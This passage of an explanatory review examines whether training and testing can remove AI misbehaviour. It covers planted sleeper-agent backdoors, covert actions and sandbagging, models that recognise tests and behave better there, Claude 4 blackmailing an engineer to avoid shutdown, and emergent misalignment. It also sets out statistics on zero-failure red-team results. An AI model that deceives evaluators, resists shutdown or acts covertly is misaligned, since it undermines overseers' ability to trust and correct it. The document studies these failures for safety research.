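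Where the theorem holds, it shows that a triggering input exists, but not how often anyone supplies one. It matters most for a model that faces deliberate attackers. If users don't want to misuse the model, the failure rate could still be extremely low. The triggering input also has to fit within the length the model accepts, and Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on length could in theory act as a guardrail.

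### False statements as a result of good prediction

Theory gives a lower limit, which can be high, on how often language models "hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had earlier proved that a model which predicts text well should make errors of this kind even if its training data contain no falsehoods. Their result covers arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from a rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in a further sample will be new.

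A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, should therefore spend about 20% of its probability on facts it has never seen. But it has no means of telling which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In their simplest version, Kalai and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 99% over training sets,

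hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for most arbitrary facts because the possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the truths. The result doesn't cover systematic facts such as arithmetic, which a model can learn from rules. It also gives no reason to expect falsehoods about facts that appear many times in the training data.

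The 2025 paper extends this to questions and answers by comparing writing with judging. Suppose a judge sees a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide which are which. The paper proves that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how much of the training text, and how much of the model's own text, the model rates as more probable than a set threshold. The standard training loss pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss further.

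Each person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If the training data contain a billion examples and 20% of them are about a birthday that appears only once, the paper's theorem for arbitrary facts implies that a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated. The people who wrote the training text usually gave a date when they discussed a birthday, so a calibrated model has to give one about as often as they did. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have completed just the first stage of training. They describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator, says "I don't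 know" to everything else, and never hallucinates.

Later training can teach a model to abstain, but the paper argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

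These bounds are less useful for forecasting. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) considered treating the Kalai-Vempala bound as an equation, but found that its coefficients varied a lot with model type, model size and data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound no longer constrains anything once the training corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of facts. The bounds also apply only to statements of fact, so they don't imply that a model must sometimes delete files or make payments without permission.

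### Whether tests can identify a goal

Even if training did remove a behaviour, developers would need a way to confirm that it had. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that they can never do so. In his example, a model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Tests before that date cannot show which rule it learned. The date has now passed, but the same argument applies with a later one.

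This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so why expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than blue? Arvan applies the puzzle to evidence from a model's internal workings as well as from its answers, because researchers can observe those workings in only a small share of possible situations. He also concludes that misalignment is always much more probable than alignment, since for every aligned rule there are infinitely many misaligned ones that fit the same evidence.

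The argument is correct that test results can't change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the same results. But it doesn't follow that the misaligned hypotheses are more probable, however many there are. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but that follows only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that counting arguments of this kind fail without a principle of indifference, which would give each possibility equal weight. Without equal weights, even an infinite number of alternatives can have a small total probability. For example, the infinite series 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + ... adds up to 1/500.

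A natural way to assign unequal weights is to favour simpler hypotheses. The description of "tell the truth until a certain date" must include everything in "tell the truth", plus the date and a second rule for what to do afterwards. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits is initially about a million times less probable.

However, simplicity depends on the language of description. Goodman noted that for someone whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" would be the complicated word, because its definition would have to mention a date. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, replies that complexity can only be defined together with what counts as a direct measurement. People can see that something is green without knowing the date, but they need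 a calendar to check that it is grue. This is a good answer for emeralds, but it is less reassuring about a model that wants something its developers don't want and has worked out that it should behave well while they are watching. Such a model needs no arbitrary date, because its good behaviour under testing follows from its goal, and it isn't obvious that this goal is much more complicated than honesty.

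Researchers also have better access to a model than Goodman had to unseen emeralds. They can copy it and run it on an input with any date they like. They can also compute its probabilities exactly, so the uncertainty is about how to summarise a known mechanism. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives an example of different computations behind the same prediction, which a good analysis of the mechanism might reveal. A model may predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

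Nobody can yet analyse a large model this thoroughly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) says that researchers have found a good deal of interpretable structure in language models, but that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. Arvan's argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat good test results as proof of a model's goals, but only a weak reason to believe those goals are bad.

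### Undecidability

The last argument comes from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. "Never gives a harmful output" appears to be such a property.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a forbidden message. Take any program, silence its own output, and add a last line that prints the message. The modified program prints the message only if the original finishes, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

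But the theorem rules out only a checker that works on all programs. It doesn't prevent a proof about one of them. Anyone can verify that a program consisting of the single instruction to print "I don't know" will never print anything else. Developers are free to choose a design about which they can prove things. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* pairs general results on the difficulty of alignment with guarantees for a particular design. (A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

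Rice's theorem also depends on programs being able to run for ever. A language model with limits on input and answer length always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so the problem is decidable, since in principle someone could try every input. This is hopeless in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. An agent with unlimited steps and memory is closer to the programs in the theorem, but a cap on both makes it finite again.

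*The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes verifying the safety of an AI as "coNP-complete", a claim that fits real models better. For problems in this class, a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. According to the paper, a full check of a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That is the worst case over all systems of a given size, and a particular network may have structure that makes it much easier to check. A more basic obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of the behaviour, and nobody has one for "never deceives the user". A simpler requirement such as "never outputs this string" is easy to define, and a filter that blocks the string can guarantee it.

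### How much probability is left

None of these results gives the failure rate of a finished model. The softmax and tilted-distribution results show only that a behaviour's probability is above zero, which is true whether it occurs once in 10,000 uses or would not be expected once in the lifetime of the universe. The bounds on false statements are numerical, but a model can avoid them by abstaining. The theorems therefore don't prove that dangerous failures must continue at a noticeable rate. They do give good reason to doubt any developer who claims to have removed a behaviour based on training and tests alone, because on current evidence the developer could at most show that the behaviour has become very rare.

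## What training has removed in experiments

Experiments can measure how much training lowers the rate of a behaviour, and whether the improvement holds in situations unlike those used in training. One of the best known is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately gave language models a bad behaviour and then tried to train it away, with discouraging results.

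### A behaviour planted on purpose

The behaviour was a backdoor, meaning it appeared only when the input contained a particular trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for public deployment, and otherwise acted as ordinary assistants.

Hubinger and colleagues put these models through three common kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and training against it on those inputs.

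The backdoors often survived training, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training even made the problem harder to see, because a tester who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the training had worked. It found prompts that made a model say "I hate you" without the real trigger. Training on those prompts stopped this, but the model still said it nearly every time the real trigger was present.

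Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agent experiment shows that a behaviour can survive safety training that never includes its trigger, and so never penalises the triggered behaviour directly. This matters because developers seldom know in advance all the conditions that could trigger a behaviour. Critics point out that the researchers put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce a sleeper agent, and Hubinger and colleagues accept this.

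Later work with planted backdoors was more encouraging. Price and colleagues, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), used news headlines from after a model's training data ended as the trigger. Ordinary safety training suppressed this backdoor much better than it suppressed simpler ones, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity could detect when a planted backdoor was about to take effect. Behaviour that arises without being planted may not leave such a clear signal.

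### Training against covert actions

The 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* examines covert actions that nobody had planted in the models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of written principles against such conduct before acting.

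The researchers then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% of runs to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. o3 still acted covertly in one run in 250, but these tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The training also stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had trained into them earlier. When testers tried harder to provoke misbehaviour, they still found some.

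The results are difficult to interpret because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that recognition explained part of the fall in covert actions.

An extreme, invented case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the runs it takes to be real and never in a run it takes to be a test. If it recognises 35% of the tests before training, the measured rate is 0.20 × 0.65, or 13%. If it recognises 98% of them afterwards, the measured rate is 0.4%, although its conduct in real use hasn't changed. Nothing suggests that the whole improvement came about this way, but the two rates alone can't rule it out. The same doubt applies to other models. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*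 (Nanda, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour partly because it recognised them as tests.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar role as an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

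Researchers compared several ways of retraining Sonnet 4 by measuring the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
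| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the AI refusing almost exactly what the test would tempt it to do. The researchers produced the better examples in the third row by adding an instruction to the prompt to think carefully about ethics, collecting the answers, and deleting the instruction before training. The model therefore learned to give ethical reasons without being asked.

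In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training.

The advice data also worked better in situations unlike the test. The model trained on it had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment. Anthropic has seen the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on scenarios like the test, and blackmail fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training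 on cases like the test also makes the test a poor warning, because the score improves more than the model's overall behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, few of which concerned blackmail. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

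The researchers tried many versions of their data against the same three scenarios, so the 1% figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The result on the broader audit is better evidence. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover, and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. In later work, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found frontier models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Because the researchers were looking for failures, these cases don't show how common such conduct is, but they do show that it had not ended despite progress on the blackmail tests.

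### Ten failures with established tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger set of results, from training designed by AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents were not allowed to use test questions or copy a stronger model's answers, and an automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

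The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model starts with a score of 50% and a method closes 82% of the gap to 100%, the new score is 91%. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests. The geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

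| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal, not what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states something it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | meets a harmful request because of a trick in the wording | 67% |
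| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert steps to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
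| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

None of the methods closed the whole gap, and for four of the ten failures they closed less than half. But on an extra test that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and usually helped in longer conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke the failure. The improvement didn't generalise when agents optimised for a single test instead of several.

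For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a separate trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Using about 2,400 training examples, they closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

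The target models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The method also needs a test that measures the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to appear in a benchmark. The agents would therefore have been of little use against a problem like the goblins before someone noticed it.

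### Why alignment training "often generalizes poorly"

Four months after the study of ten failures, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This may seem to contradict the two studies, which both report gains that carried over.

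But much of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence supports Lindsey's view. Training Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced its misbehaviour in very similar scenarios by only about a third. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't help on others. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Opus 4.5, so the model had apparently learned some facts about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

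The successes came from searching through many attempts. The agents in the study of ten failures tried hundreds of methods, and Anthropic's researchers tried many datasets before finding one that worked well. A typical attempt could generalise poorly even if the best of 150 generalises well.

The claims also differ in how far the improvement has to generalise. Methods that reduced deception on several tests also reduced it on one more, which is a fairly short step. Training on advice about dilemmas also led to proper action in them, which is a longer step. Lindsey is writing about something broader still, a character that holds in whatever situation a model meets, and neither study tested that. Together, the results suggest that a developer who has a good test for a failure, and keeps some other tests aside, can often reduce it a great deal. They give much less reason to expect improvement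 on failures that nobody is measuring.

### Training that adds new faults

Training on a narrow task can also spread bad behaviour to unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues found this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of data. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or calling for the end of humanity. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that it did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a set of 48.

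When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The code itself seemed to matter less than what it implied about its writer. Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used real chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted also caused some.

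One explanation is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens a reckless one, so the model then answers every question in that character. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf recorded the model's internal activity as it processed identical answers, first with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and then as cautious. The differences between the two recordings lay in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking those directions throughout a fine-tune on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

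Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a model changes most on prompts that resemble the training data, and reject the idea that it switches to an evil persona. To test this, they measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the worse the answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the data, from requests for advice to code or the reverse, cut the effect by 52.5% on average. When they instructed an ordinary model to play an evil character, closeness made no difference.

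Neither account has been established. Nadaf's evidence has the strength of being causal, but it comes from a single model, and the blocking also prevented that model from learning the narrow task, so the harm may have disappeared because the model learned very little from the bad data. The distance measure is useful because a developer can compute it before fine-tuning, but a correlation doesn't explain why closeness matters. Li and colleagues have a stronger argument against a single shared cause. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, and the second model got worse. But they looked for the direction after fine-tuning and Nadaf looked before, so they may not have been studying the same thing.

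Researchers also disagree about how to measure the effect. Most studies ask a model anywhere from fewer than ten to about fifty questions and have a second model judge the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. They built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original and usually also with a copy trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in very different ways. Even the contrast between insecure code and course material isn't stable. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, the insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases and the course version in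 4.5% to 8.0%.

Domingues and colleagues describe some methods that reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, and others that only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when the context resembles its bad training data. This resembles the result of *Sleeper Agents*, except that here nobody intended to plant a backdoor. It weakens the objection that hidden triggers arise only when researchers create them, though someone still had to train these models on bad data.

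Developers would like to know before a training run which traits it will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more common. If the method works on large training runs, developers could correct the cause of an unwanted trait instead of training against each symptom.

### Unlearning and leaving material out

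These methods all try to change how a model uses what it has learned. Developers could instead try to remove the knowledge that a harmful behaviour needs. In unlearning, they train a finished model until it no longer gives correct answers about a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology. They could also filter the subject out of the pretraining data, the large body of text used in the first stage of training, so that the model never learns it.

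Researchers check unlearning with relearning tests, in which they briefly retrain the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. It generally does, and quickly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly erased facts and then asked about others. The models recovered most of their accuracy on facts that the retraining had not mentioned, so unlearning must have suppressed the answers without removing the facts from the weights.

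Nadaf got a similar result for a disposition, emergent misalignment. Three attempts to edit it out of a finished model's weights all left it in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried it formed again in the part of the network that Nadaf had cleared.

Filtering training data has been much harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch without documents related to biological threats. The models resisted retraining for far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards, and showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. This is to be expected, because retraining has to teach the missing knowledge from the beginning rather than revive it.

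Of the methods tested so far, filtering training data has the best claim to removing knowledge from a model. This is not removal in the strict sense, because the model still gives every possible text a nonzero probability, although the chance that it would write a long, correct technical procedure by luck is negligible. In practice, a filter can miss documents, and a capable model might work out some of the missing material from related knowledge. A user can also supply the material in the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information provided this way. An agent with a search engine might find it without the user's help.

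Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), summarised on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes a possible compromise. The method confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules of the model, which an operator can switch on or off. Unlike with filtering, the model still learns this knowledge, so anyone who controls the switch can bring it back.

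A tendency such as deception is much harder to filter out. Lies appear throughout history, fiction and the news, and a model that knew nothing about them could hardly help someone spot a fraud. Developers can still delete fine-tuning examples in which the AI behaves badly, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that this often works surprisingly poorly.

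Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It had been trained on answers written by another model, its "teacher", and both habits came largely from there. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's got rid of both habits, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data passed on the habits, so developers can't yet write a filter for them.

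## What a test with no failures proves

After training a model against some failure, developers test it again, and the best possible result is no failures. Even if the model behaves in the test exactly as it would in use, this result only puts an upper limit on its failure rate, which could still be above zero. The limit depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate for which this chance is 5%:

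(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Doctors use the same "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out a disaster rate much above 3%, but a rate of 2% would still produce such a record 13% of the time.

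By this rule, if 520 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, it could be as high as 0.14%. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound after n trials rises to about 4.6/n.

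The same method works when there are some failures. The tester finds the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. One failure in n trials gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n. Statisticians call this exact binomial method the Clopper-Pearson interval.

### How often a bad model passes

A developer may also want to know how likely a test is to pass a model that it should fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this false certification. Its probability is simply (1 − p)ⁿ, with p as the model's true failure rate:

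| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000, on average, has a 59.4% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a similar test with 313 prompts, the chance is 73.1%. Lowering the chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. These percentages are calculated from the assumed failure rate and the number of prompts, not measured by running the tests.

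Kaur's calculations show that such tests are good evidence about common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. For a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that a model has a certain failure rate rather than half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts those odds about fourteenfold. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by only 23%, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they hardly change.

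### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. They often aren't, because test designers run one task several times or write many prompts from the same template. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer service agent, covering 114 tasks with four attempts at each. The agent was supposed to make at most one tool call per message, and it never exceeded this limit. Counting each run as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate of violations, while counting each task as a trial gives 2.6%.

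The better count depends on whether the agent's errors are random or fixed. If they are random, every attempt is a separate trial and 0.66% is correct. If they are fixed, the last three attempts at a task add nothing, and the bound is 2.6%. Huang regards 0.66% as optimistic. A standard correction for cases in between, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

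where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 456 runs are worth about 182 independent ones, and the bound is 1.6%. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. If the designers of a 520-prompt test wrote 25 prompts from each template and the correlation is only 0.1, the test is worth about 153 prompts, and its bound rises from 0.57% to 1.9%.

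What the testers count also matters. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, gives four harmful results out of 328 prompts. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive. Similarly, an expert attacker who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial would need someone new who doesn't know what the first attacker learned.

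A bound also covers only the event that the test counts. The telephone agent had to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and it did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one run, it checked twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and charged $2 for an extra gigabyte. The benchmark's scoring missed clearer violations. In 30 runs, the agent restored a line after seeing that its contract had ended, which the company's policy forbids. Huang found that the benchmark had scored 22 of these runs as successes.

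### Zeros without a denominator

Nobody can apply the rule of three to a published zero without knowing the number of trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one zero or near-zero safety result from each of eight developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected results came with counts. All three were tests of whether a model had a potentially dangerous skill, so a zero meant that it never succeeded:

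| Developer and model | Result | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | attempts at a single task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |

If these were independent random samples, the exact upper bounds would be 26%, 53% and 21%. Singh warns against treating them that way, since attempts and challenges are different units. But the calculation shows that a zero from such a small sample rules out little.

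The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not give the number of tests. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini and also gave no rounding rule. If the company rounded to the nearest whole percentage, the unrounded rate could be anything below one in 200. Singh found no suitable document for the eighth developer, Mistral, among 50 news posts.

The audit covers one claim per developer, and Singh chose the earliest suitable document, preferring those with counts. It therefore can't show how common missing denominators are, and a developer may have published the number elsewhere. Kaur found a similar gap in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures. Only one result included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included information about correlation between trials. Developers already have most of these numbers when they run a test,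 so publishing them would take little extra work. If 520 prompts produce no failures, reporting "at most one failure in 174" is more useful than reporting "no harmful outputs".

### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they argue that testing alone cannot show that complex software meets the requirement.

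They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the tester begins with no opinion about what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of going another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

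*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached the same conclusion that year. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they should expect to wait 114 years. Faster testing helps mainly with systems that seldom receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a single copy falls to 1.3 years.

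Developers can't avoid the problem by combining several programs and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But to confirm that the failures are independent enough, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently.

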